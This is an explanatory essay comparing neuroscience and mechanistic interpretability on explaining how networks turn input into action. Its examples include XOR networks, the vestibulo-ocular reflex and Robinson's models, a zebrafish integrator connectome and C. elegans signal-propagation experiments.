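# Why we cannot yet say how brains and trained neural networks turn input into action

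## What it would mean to say how input leads to output

Neuroscientists study how nervous systems turn light, sound, touch and taste into movement. An artificial neural network turns numbers, which may stand for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, into other numbers, which may stand for a label, the next word or the angle of a robot's elbow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, try to work out the computation inside a trained network from its weights and activity. Both groups know a great deal about the parts of the systems they study, and for some systems they have the complete wiring. Neither can yet fully explain how a large system's input leads to its output.

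### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols, y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is the constant. The function f often just keeps the sum if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. Activity in one unit raises the next unit's sum if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

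Units sit in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and the units in between are called hidden units. A network with many hidden layers is a deep network. Depth is efficient because later layers can reuse what earlier layers have computed. But Faries and Raja point out in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts* that with each layer past the input, it gets harder to say which features, or combinations of features, the layer represents.

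A program, rather than a person, sets the weights during training, usually starting from random ones. It feeds the network an example, such as a photograph of a cat, compares the output with the right answer and computes an error. It then works out, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly (the standard method is backpropagation), and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose raising a weight of 0.40 by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002. The slope is 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 the new weight is 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38. The program repeats this for all the weights, over a great many examples.

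People specify a neural network's layout, the measure of error and the rule for changing weights, and training then finds the values of the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge of those objects lies in millions of weights.

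Training can produce any solution that lowers the error, including one the designer never considered. The roboticist Dean Pomerleau trained an early neural network to steer a van, but it went wrong at a bridge. According to Scientific American, he discovered only after extensive testing that the network had been using the grass along the roadside to determine the road's direction.

A brain resembles such a network in outline. Neurons receive signals from other neurons through synapses of varying strength, and experience changes those strengths. The neurons between the senses and the muscles correspond to the hidden units. But the differences are large. Most neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter. Neurons come in many types, and chemical signals can change how a whole circuit behaves. Brain wiring is also full of loops, so activity feeds back into itself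 and the state of the system changes over time. Some artificial networks, called recurrent networks, have loops too. Nobody has shown that brains learn by backpropagation, and evolution and development build much of the brain's structure before any learning starts.

Genes cannot specify everything an adult knows. Lillicrap and Kording note that human DNA holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, much of it redundant, and that most of its some 20,000 genes have no specific bearing on the brain. An adult's knowledge of tens of thousands of kinds of object must therefore come largely from the world, as the content of a network's weights does. An engineer, however, can read every weight of an artificial network at any moment and run any experiment on it. For brains, even a complete map of the neurons and the synapses between them, called a connectome, exists only for small animals.

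### Listing the steps and stating the method

In one sense, we can already explain an artificial network. Anyone who has the weights can write down, in order, every multiplication between the photograph and the label "cat", and arrive at the right answer. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object on these grounds to calling any network a mysterious black box. They argue that people designed and built these systems, and so know the mechanism and what it is for.

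A list of every multiplication in a network does describe its mechanism, but the list is as long as the computation itself. Someone who had read all of it still could not say which features of the input the network relies on, or how it would respond to a picture of a cat wearing a hat. People want a shorter account that they can hold in mind and use. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that nobody they knew could say how a network tells a cat from a dog, or prefers one move to another in the board game Go, except by referring vaguely to weights and elementary operations. They said success would be a language for describing networks that was good enough for engineers to write a powerful network directly, without training it.

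A computation can be described briefly only if it can be compressed a great deal. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that a system with human-like abilities would be more like Go, because so much of what it has to know consists of particular facts. For example, it has to know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, which can't be derived from a general principle.

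The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* argues, more hopefully, that describing a network weight by weight is like describing a gas atom by atom, which is too detailed for most purposes. Physicists understand a gas through its temperature, pressure and volume, and by this argument a network should have similar high-level quantities of its own. Lillicrap and Kording had already doubted this comparison for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep no long record of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems. Since 2019 researchers have found short accounts of parts of several networks, and a nearly complete account of a very small one.

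### Opacity

Philosophers call the lack of such an account opacity. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the elements that bear on whether and why the process's results deserve belief. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person but not to another, and it can stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it.

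*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels of transparency. A whole model is transparent if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Its components are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The training algorithm is transparent if people understand how it behaves, for instance if they can prove that it will converge on a single solution. Large deep networks do badly on all three, but Lipton warned against blaming the type of model. A deep enough decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions, is less transparent than a compact neural network, even though decision trees have a reputation for being readable. Lipton added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. The reasons people give for their actions can be informative,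 but they are unlikely to reveal how the brain produced those actions.

A trained neural network can be opaque even to expert users, including the people who built it. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) argues that the network is not literally a black box to these users, since they can inspect so much of its inside, but that it lacks intelligibility. The paper borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, under which scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. A simple linear model of a neuron in the visual system passes this test, because anyone who knows the model can tell without calculating that more light in the region that excites the neuron will bring a stronger response. With a large trained network, even the builder often has to run it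 to find out how it will respond.

A system is opaque when people can inspect its parts but nobody can state, in a form people can understand and use, how it gets from input to output. This definition doesn't specify what causes opacity. Most writers blame the size and complexity of the networks. Faries and Raja blame the theory that cognitive scientists bring to them, which has scientists look for definite computations over definite representations but gives them no way to match either to groups of units. They would turn instead to ecological psychology, which explains perception through the information available in an animal's surroundings. If they are right, a better vocabulary could make a network less opaque without changing its weights. That seems possible, though the new vocabulary would still have to let researchers make predictions that they could not make with the old one.

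### Two networks for one task

Accounts of a system can also answer different questions. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the steps that transform them, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. A shop till, for example, adds prices, but it may use decimal or binary digits and be built from gears or transistors. A customer cannot work out these details just from knowing that the till adds, or work out that it adds from a full list of its gears alone. How input leads to output is mostly a question about the algorithmic level, which is the hardest of the three to observe directly.

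A very small task shows how much freedom there is at that level. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise, cannot do this task. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so the weights on a and b are each greater than t. The sum of the weights is then greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in 1969 and, as Faries and Raja recount, also showed that an additional layer removes it.

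A network with two hidden units can compute the XOR of a and b in more than one way. In network A, one hidden unit computes OR (it responds if a + b > 0.5) and the other computes AND (a + b > 1.5). The output unit subtracts AND from OR and responds if the result exceeds 0.5. In network B, one hidden unit detects a without b (a − b > 0.5) and the other detects b without a (b − a > 0.5). The output unit adds the two and responds if the sum exceeds 0.5.

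| a | b | A: OR | A: AND | A: output | B: a without b | B: b without a | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns are identical, but the hidden columns differ. Many different internal arrangements can produce the same input-output behaviour, a property called non-uniqueness. No one could work out which network they had from its outputs on these four inputs, however often they tested it.

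### Looking inside

To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine the hidden units. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use much the same methods to do this, and The Transmitter's *Trading places* observes that machine-learning researchers who do not borrow neuroscience's tools often reinvent them.

The oldest method is to record a unit and find out what it responds to. In network B, recording would reveal a unit that is active only when a alone is on. The method works less well when the representation is distributed, meaning that many units together represent each item and each unit helps represent many items.

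Decoding, or probing, means training a simple readout to predict some quantity from the internal activity. In network A, the two hidden units add up to the number of inputs that are on, but when only one is on, no readout can recover which, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden pattern. In network B, the difference between the hidden units gives a − b, which identifies the active input when there is just one, but the hidden pattern is the same when both inputs are off as when both are on. A successful readout does not show that the network uses the information. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a state carries information, whether the information is in a format that later stages could use, and whether they do use it. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of an object, but a simple linear readout cannot extract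 it. A representation, in the sense that matters for explaining behaviour, is a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that later stages use.

To find out how a system uses one of its parts, an experimenter has to interfere with it. In a lesion, or ablation, the experimenter removes or silences a part and watches the output. Silencing the second hidden unit turns network A into an OR gate, which is wrong only when both inputs are on, and makes network B wrong only when b alone is on. In stimulation, or steering, the experimenter forces a part or a pattern to be active. Forcing the second hidden unit on makes network A answer 0 to every input and network B answer 1.

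When researchers record thousands of units, they often use dimension reduction. They look for a few combinations of units that capture most of the variation in activity, then plot the state of the whole population as a point moving through two or three dimensions. All of these methods can mislead, even on machines that engineers fully understand.

In the two hand-built networks, each hidden unit has a single job, and a couple of interventions are enough to show how the network works. Trained networks are harder to explain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or, then searched it exhaustively for circuits, meaning subnetworks that do the task by themselves. They found 85 that did it perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent readings of its units as logic gates.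 They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units whose activity matched an algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the experimenters altered those steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways between them. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

These are small networks with more capacity than their tasks need, and the number of readings fell when the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once. Still, anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks now has to show why it would.

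### Four tests of an explanation

We can judge the many candidate accounts of how input leads to output by four tests, which apply equally well to an eye reflex, a fly and a language model.

An explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish accuracy, the probability that an explanation gives to the data it was made to fit, from fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data that nobody had when they devised it. The two hand-built networks illustrate the difference when both receive a new input, a = 0.6, b = 0.6. In network A the sum is 1.2, so the OR unit responds, the AND unit does not, and the output is 1. In network B both differences are zero, so the output is 0. The description "it computes exclusive-or" fits all the earlier data for both networks but does not predict their outputs for this input, whereas an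 account of the hidden units predicts both correctly.

An explanation should also predict the effects of interventions, because a model can predict well and still have the wrong mechanism. In a 2020 study described in Nautilus, Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel fitted flexible models to artificial data whose internal dynamics they knew. Some of the models that predicted best were the least like the system that had generated the data. Lesions and stimulation reveal such errors, since a model with the wrong mechanism will usually be wrong about what happens when someone alters the system's internal parts.

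An explanation can be short and clear but cover only part of a system's behaviour. For example, "it responds when any input is on" describes exclusive-or correctly for three of the four input combinations, but fails when both inputs are on, which is the case that distinguishes exclusive-or from ordinary "or". An explanation of a larger system should include how much of the behaviour it accounts for and which inputs were used to measure this.

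The last requirement is that the explanation be much shorter than the system. Otherwise a copy of the weights would easily meet the other three, since it predicts everything, including the result of every lesion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several measures of simplicity, including the number of entities an explanation posits and its length in bits, and they find that current interpretability methods often neglect simplicity. "OR minus AND" saves little because each exclusive-or network has only nine numbers, but the saving is essential for a network with billions of weights. For a single nerve cell, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley captured the nerve impulse with four variables and a handful of parameters, as The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recalls.

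None of this guarantees that only one explanation will qualify. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and for many practical purposes an explanation that predicts and allows control may be enough. A harder problem is the trade-off between coverage and brevity. If a skill is like Go, shortening the account always leaves out some of the behaviour, so there may be no account that is both short enough to grasp and complete enough to count as an explanation of the whole.

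## The reflex that steadies the eyes

The vestibulo-ocular reflex turns the eyes in the opposite direction to the head at almost the same speed, so a person can keep reading a road sign while turning their head. The reflex begins in the semicircular canals, three fluid-filled loops in each inner ear that respond to head rotation. Its shortest path has three neurons. The first runs from a canal to the brainstem, the second connects it to a motor neuron, and the motor neuron drives an eye muscle. *A How-to-Model Guide for Neuroscience* calls the eye-movement system arguably the best understood neural system, and gives much of the credit to the models of David A. Robinson, an engineer who worked at Johns Hopkins University. Robinson came to doubt that anyone could explain even this system neuron by neuron.

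Robinson (1991), in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, listed the features that make the system simple. The muscles that pull an eye in opposite directions never contract together, and the load on them never changes, so an equation can relate the motor neurons' firing to the position of the eye. An arm has no such equation, because the same command moves it differently when the hand is holding a suitcase. The signal from the canals is also simple. Their nerve fibres fire at around 100 spikes a second when the head is still, and the rate rises when the head turns one way and falls when it turns the other, in proportion to the head's speed. Because the rate stays well above zero, the proportion holds over a wide range of speeds, and it also holds for the neurons further along.

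### One turn of the head

A motor neuron of the eye muscles follows a short equation:

firing rate = F₀ + k × eye position + r × eye velocity

F₀ is the firing rate when the eye looks straight ahead. The tissue around the eye pulls it back towards the centre like a spring, so holding it to one side takes k extra spikes per second for each degree. The tissue also resists movement, more strongly the faster the eye moves, so moving the eye takes a further r spikes per second for each degree per second. Physiologists find k from moments when the eye is still and the last term is zero. They then subtract the position part from the firing rate during rapid movements and get r from what remains, as *A Single Intraventricular Injection of VEGF Leads to Long-Term Neurotrophic Effects in Axotomized Motoneurons* describes.

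This example uses F₀ = 100, k = 4 and r = 1, round figures close to published averages for monkeys. The head turns left at 20 degrees per second for half a second, so the eyes must turn right at the same speed and finish 10 degrees to the right of centre. The table gives the firing rates of two motor neurons, one for a muscle that pulls the eye right and one for the muscle that opposes it.

| Moment | Eye position | Eye velocity | Rightward neuron | Leftward neuron |
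|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 0° | 0°/s | 100 | 100 |
| Start of the turn | 0° | 20°/s | 120 | 80 |
| Halfway | 5° | 20°/s | 140 | 60 |
| End, still moving | 10° | 20°/s | 160 | 40 |
| After the turn | 10° | 0°/s | 140 | 60 |

After the turn, the canals are back at their resting rate, but the rightward neuron must keep firing at 140 spikes a second to hold the eye in place. If both neurons returned to 100 spikes a second, the eye would drift back to the centre with a time constant of r/k, here a quarter of a second. After one second, less than 0.2 degrees of the original 10 would remain.

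The canals supply only velocity, so the brainstem has to integrate velocity, or add it up over time, to get position. Robinson inferred that a "neural integrator" must exist before anyone had recorded from one. *Two Electrical Engineers, One Problem, and Evolution Produced the Same Solution* recounts how he measured the tension in eye muscles during saccades, the eyes' quick jumps from one target to another. He found a short pulse of high tension followed by a lower, steady tension that held the eye in place. Physiologists knew which neurons produced the pulse but not where the steady signal came from. They later located the integrator in the brainstem.

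A single neuron can't do this job because its extra firing after a brief input dies away with a time constant of about 5 milliseconds, according to *A geometric method for eigenvalue problems with low-rank perturbations*. Neurons that excite one another can hold a signal for longer. If a fraction w of the group's activity feeds back to it, the time constant becomes 5 milliseconds divided by (1 − w), which is half a second for w = 0.99 and ten seconds for w = 0.9995. At w = 1.001, the activity grows by itself and the eyes move off to one side. The feedback therefore needs very precise tuning. Visual errors reaching the cerebellum might provide it, but according to *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* (2025), no known earlier work showed how the cerebellum could learn the tuning in the first place.

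### What the neurons in between carry

The brainstem receives three velocity commands for the eyes. One comes from the reflex, one from the saccade system, and one from the pursuit system, which lets the eyes follow a moving target. An engineer's block diagram shows three arrows meeting at the motor neurons. When physiologists put electrodes into the region, however, they found neurons whose firing rate was

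R = R₀ + a × pursuit + b × reflex + c × saccade

where a, b and c could take any values, apparently at random from one neuron to the next.

In *Distributed Parallel Processing in the Vestibulo-Oculomotor System*, Anastasio and Robinson (1989) trained artificial networks on the same task to see whether learning would produce the same diversity. The hidden units learned a distributed representation of the three commands, with the same kinds of mixtures as the neurons.

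An example with two neurons shows why this works. Suppose a motor neuron must receive the sum of the reflex command V and the pursuit command P. If one neuron carries 2V − P and another carries 2P − V, the motor neuron adds them to get V + P. The second neuron fires less when the reflex commands a movement in the direction its own motor neuron pulls, so someone who recorded from it alone might well conclude that it belonged to the opposing muscle. Countless other pairs have the same sum, and a learning rule that only reduces the error does not favor the pair in which each neuron carries one command.

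Directions in space were just as mixed. Robinson described a second network that took signals from the four vertical canals and drove the four muscles that turn the eye up and down and roll it. From the standard mathematical description, he expected a neuron in between to respond best to rotation about an axis between a canal's and a muscle's. Instead, the hidden units' preferred axes pointed in many directions, and so did those of neurons recorded in cats. Robinson wondered whether it meant anything to ask, as physiologists often do, which coordinate system such units work in.

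Robinson had a similar doubt about the integrator, for which block diagrams offer two designs. In one, an integrator runs alongside a direct path for velocity. In the other, the direct path has a feedback loop around it containing a model of the eye and its muscles. If 1/s stands for integration over time and T for the time constant r/k, the first design multiplies a velocity command by T + 1/s. The second multiplies it by T ÷ (1 − 1/(1 + sT)), which simplifies to the same expression, so no measurement of the output can distinguish the two. Robinson and a colleague then trained a recurrent network to integrate, using the slip of the image across the retina as the error. The network contained both feedforward and feedback paths, and all its hidden units carried both velocity and position in varying proportions, much as real integrator neurons do. He suspected that the network might include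 both designs at once, which would make it pointless to ask which was correct.

### Robinson's conclusion

Robinson (1992), in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, observed that engineers use neural networks to control systems too complex for conventional methods, but don't study the hidden units because they could interpret very little of what they saw. Neurophysiologists, by contrast, spend their careers studying such units. Robinson argued that hidden units hold "bits and scraps" of signals, which give obscure hints about what the network does and no information about how each unit processes its inputs. Even someone who knows a system's function exactly, and has elegant mathematics for it, can predict very little about its interneurons. Robinson suggested that single units would become harder to interpret as tasks became more complex. He concluded that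 explaining any real neural network cell by cell was "futile", and that neuroscientists might have to be content with understanding the brain at higher levels of organisation.

The eye-movement work strongly supports the point about prediction. Robinson knew what the system was for, had an equation for its output and could record from its neurons, but the block diagrams had not led anyone to expect the mixtures. "Futile" is a much stronger claim. In an artificial network, anyone can read the weights and check that the mixtures add up to the right command. Robinson could not do this for the brain because he had only the mixtures. A year earlier, he had treated this as a limit of technology. Nobody could yet observe how small groups of neighbouring neurons exchange signals, and he wrote that if this never changed, physiologists would have to settle for describing what groups of cells do but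 not how they do it.

### A network that locates what the eyes see

David Zipser and Richard Andersen had meanwhile trained a network whose mixed units were easier to understand. To reach for a cup, an animal needs to know where the cup is relative to its body, but the image on the retina gives its position only relative to the direction of gaze. If the cup appears 20 degrees to the right of the direction of gaze and the eyes point 15 degrees to the left, the cup is 5 degrees to the right of where the head is facing.

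Andersen had recorded from neurons in area 7a, a part of the monkey's parietal cortex. Monkeys and people with damage to the parietal cortex can see objects but cannot reach for them accurately. The neurons in area 7a responded to particular patches of the retina, and the direction of gaze made the response stronger or weaker. Andersen's group never found a neuron there that responded to a fixed place relative to the head. Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations for visual-motor integration*, modelled the firing rate A as the product G × W, where W depends on where the image falls on the retina and G on where the eyes are pointing.

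The network had a 10 × 10 grid of retinal inputs and four inputs for eye position. One layer of hidden units connected these to outputs that gave the target's position relative to the head. Training by backpropagation brought the error below the 8 degrees between neighbouring retinal inputs within about 1,000 trials. Like the monkeys' neurons, the hidden units responded to input from particular patches of the retina, and eye position changed how strongly they responded. No single hidden unit gave the target's position relative to the head, but the output units could compute it from all of them together.

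Zipser, in *Modeling cortical computation*, estimated that the network's units matched about half the neurons in the area. In 22% of the recorded neurons, the response peaked at one direction of gaze, but the network never produced units of this kind. The most irregular receptive fields in the monkeys looked more like those of the network before training than after it. On the other hand, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1991), in *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, got a similar result with a form of reinforcement learning, so the resemblance does not depend on backpropagation, which brains may lack. However, the resemblance was between responses, and different wiring can produce the same responses. The network did give an intelligible role to a neuron that looks ambiguous by itself, because Andersen and Zipser had specified the task and could examine all the units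 at once.

### The replies

Eberhard Fetz, who studied how the cortex controls limb muscles, also had an article in the same issue, and several commentators found it too gloomy about recording from single neurons. In his response, *Saving the baby*, Fetz (1992) agreed with Robinson that simple labels fail. He wrote that the more situations physiologists test, the fewer neurons in the motor cortex keep matching a single quantity, such as the direction of movement. But he was more hopeful about what to do next. A physiologist who knows only an animal neuron's responses has to guess its function, while a modeller can establish a hidden unit's function by tracing its connections. If the unit and the neuron respond alike in the same task, the unit's function is a reasonable hypothesis about the neuron's. Two commentators objected that researchers could pick out the hidden units that happened to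 look right. Fetz accepted the danger and proposed checking that both the units and the neurons were typical of their systems.

Fetz also responded to a commentary by Albert Fuchs and colleagues, who studied eye movements and thought the neurons' signals were much more orderly than Robinson did. They held that even neurons several synapses away from the motor neurons had a robust relation to eye movement. Fetz replied that such neurons are easy to find if one ignores the complicated ones. Fuchs and Robinson both suggested that the system works despite "rogue" cells with the wrong signals, because cells with appropriate signals outnumber them. Fetz thought the rogue cells might be necessary, with their inappropriate components cancelling out. The neuron that carries 2P − V is one such cell. Without it, the motor neuron would receive 2V − P, and pursuit would push the eye the wrong way. If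 rogue cells were merely outnumbered, silencing them should do no harm. The lesions of the time could not test this because, as Fetz pointed out, they reveal only the net effect of most of the cells they damage.

Tsuda (1992), in *Nonlinear dynamical systems theory and engineering neural network*, objected that Robinson had given up on single neurons without considering the timing of their activity. Some neurons in the visual cortex change their preferred orientation during a response, which an average firing rate would hide. This objection matters less for the eye reflex, where firing rates alone predict the movement well, than for the cortex, to which Robinson had extended his conclusion. Tsuda was closer to Robinson on how much one neuron can convey, holding, for example, that only collective activity is meaningful in the rabbit's olfactory bulb.

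### The wiring of a fish's integrator

Three decades later, researchers could trace the connections that Robinson had lacked. In *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior from a synaptic wiring diagram*, Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024) used an electron microscope to image a 250 by 120 by 80 micrometre block of hindbrain from a six-day-old zebrafish. The block included the integrator for horizontal eye movements. Neurons were traced by software, and experienced players of the online game Eyewire corrected the software's mistakes. The resulting map has 75,163 synapses and 2,884 neurons, including some fragments whose cell bodies lay outside the block.

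The researchers used an algorithm to sort the 540 neurons with strong recurrent connections into groups that connect mostly among themselves. The algorithm found two such groups in a part of the brain that anatomists had described as diffuse. One group, of 251 neurons, connects mainly to the cells controlling body movement, and the other, of 289, connects mainly to those controlling the eyes. The eye group divided again into two, roughly one for each eye. Each half contained a loop of three blocks of neurons, in which the first excites the second, the second excites the third, and the third excites the first. Theorists had long supposed that the integrator relied on positive feedback, and these loops are the wiring for it.

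The loops also suggest how the two eyes work together. In the pattern of activity that feeds back on itself most strongly, both loops are active at once, which would turn both eyes the same way. In the next strongest pattern, one loop's activity rises as the other's falls, which would let the eyes move in opposite directions.

Modellers usually start from recorded activity and search for weights that reproduce it. Vishwanathan and colleagues took the weights from the map, making each connection proportional to the share of the receiving neuron's synapses that came from the sender. They had to assume, from earlier studies, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and they used simple linear units. They gave the model a burst of input like the one that causes a saccade and measured how strongly each unit's firing afterwards depended on eye position. They compared the results with recordings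 from other fish, made by calcium imaging, which tracks neurons' activity through changes in fluorescence.

The model and the recordings agreed well. In both, vestibular neurons hardly responded to eye position, integrator neurons varied widely, and the neurons that drive the eye muscles responded most. The model also reproduced how activity faded after a saccade, but it predicted two distinct clusters among the neurons driving the muscles, which the recordings did not clearly show. When the researchers counted every place where two neurons came close enough to connect, instead of the actual synapses, the model's responses to eye position no longer matched the recordings.

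Robinson was therefore too pessimistic about the integrator. A model based on its wiring can predict what kinds of signals its neurons will carry and show which connections sustain them, which is an answer to the "how" that he feared physiologists might never get. But the researchers did not predict the activity of any individual neuron, because the recorded neurons came from different fish, and they suggest that doing so might take much more detailed modelling of cells and synapses. They also had to go beyond the map to match the way activity faded, adjusting the overall strength of the connections and giving each unit a time constant of about one second, about 200 times the 5 milliseconds usual in older models.

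One of their controls also supports Robinson's preference for higher levels of organisation. When they scrambled the connections at random but kept the number of synapses within and between the two main blocks of the eye group, the model still matched the recordings reasonably well. It no longer did when they scrambled the whole eye group as a single block. For the signals they measured, which block connected to which mattered much more than the exact partners of each neuron. A short explanation based on two coupled blocks therefore captures most of what the full wiring diagram predicts about these signals.

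The fish were also making spontaneous eye movements in the dark while holding still, so the experiment did not test the mixtures of reflex, saccade and pursuit commands that had led Robinson to his conclusion. The researchers also did not compare the model with the effects of silencing particular neurons. Earlier experiments had silenced the integrator on one side of the brain, and *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (2014) reports that the fish could still hold their gaze over the opposite half of its range. Vishwanathan and colleagues used evidence of this kind to justify modelling only one side, so matching it cannot also count as a successful prediction. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, other wiring-based models have also mostly predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained.

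## The roundworm and the crab: circuits whose wiring is known

In 1986, John White and his colleagues published a map of nearly the whole nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whereas the zebrafish map covered only one small block of hindbrain. The worm is about a millimetre long. Its usual form has 302 neurons, and a trained observer can find the same ones in every individual. The mapping took about a decade. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe how skilled researchers followed each neuron with felt-tip pens across printed electron microscope images. The map left a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) presented an updated map based partly on new images.

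Many biologists hailed the 1986 map as a blueprint for the flow of signals, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. The worm crawls, turns, feeds, lays eggs, avoids harmful chemicals and learns, but four decades later nobody can use the map to explain how it gets from what it senses to what it does. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

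### What the wiring diagram does not show

A recent model of part of the worm makes it easy to see what is missing. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates the premotor neurons, whose activity switches the worm between crawling forwards and backwards. In the published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the activity xᵢ of each neuron follows the equation

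τ × dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ) + β × Σ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σ Aᵢⱼ σ(xⱼ)

The left side is how fast the activity changes, with τ setting the timescale. On the right, f is what the cell would do by itself. The W terms stand for gap junctions, electrical connections that make the activity of two neurons more alike. The A terms stand for chemical synapses, and σ sets negative values to zero, as in many artificial units.

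A connectome shows which entries of W and A are not zero, and the number of contacts gives a rough idea of their size, but it does not show whether an entry of A is positive or negative. Biologists can often guess the sign from the genes the two cells express, but the guess may be wrong. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

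The function f depends on the ion channels in the cell's membrane, which do not appear on the map either. In most worm neurons, the voltage rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking, as *Neural Interactome* describes, so a modeller cannot simply use the equations for a typical spiking neuron.

The equation has no term for peptides that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. In 2023, biologists published a map of the "wireless" links these peptides could make between neurons. According to UKRI's *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*, the wireless network is denser than the wired one, has different hubs, and reaches neurons that the wiring leaves isolated. The equation also treats W and A as constants, although hunger, arousal and learning can change how strongly one neuron affects another.

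The modellers filled in the missing quantities from recordings, and their simulated neurons switched between forward and reverse at seemingly random moments, much as real ones do. But more than a hundred other neurons feed into the premotor group, and the model takes their activity from recordings too. It therefore covers one of the last steps before movement and does not explain how sensation leads to movement.

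### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Researchers can find the missing signs and strengths directly by activating one neuron and watching the others. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this across the worm's head, which contains 188 neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein that activates the cell, an indicator for calcium imaging, and coloured labels that identify each neuron. They held each worm still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a light pulse of at most half a second at a single neuron and recorded the rest. In 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, counting A to B and B to A separately.

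In 1,310 pairs of neurons, about 6%, one neuron responded to stimulation of the other consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. Pairs directly connected by a synapse were more likely to pass, and the chance fell as the shortest route between the two neurons grew longer. But in a large fraction of the directly connected pairs, stimulating one neuron had no reliable effect on the other.

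The map could still be right. If neuron A excites B with strength 0.5 and C with strength 0.8, and C inhibits B with strength 0.5, then the direct path contributes 0.5 to B and the path through C contributes 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4. The total is 0.1, which may be too small to detect. If C inhibited B with strength 0.7 instead, the total would be −0.06, and A would slightly inhibit a neuron that it excites directly. A fair prediction from anatomy therefore has to add up all the routes from A to B.

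Randi and colleagues did this with a simulation that combined the connectome's synapse counts, signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the predicted sizes fit the measurements very poorly across all pairs. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time, was below zero, so the predictions were worse than that guess. When they chose the signs and strengths that best matched the measurements, without adding connections, the fit improved but was still poor.

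Signals outside the synapses account for part of the mismatch. The researchers repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of peptides and some other transmitters, and the anatomical predictions fitted these worms somewhat better. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but three types of neuron responded strongly when the researchers stimulated it in normal worms. The shortest synaptic routes to them take two or three steps and rely on contacts that appear in just one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses shrank or vanished in the mutants. The researchers also found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but not in mutants. These pairs may communicate only outside synapses, yet their signals travelled about as quickly as those between other pairs.

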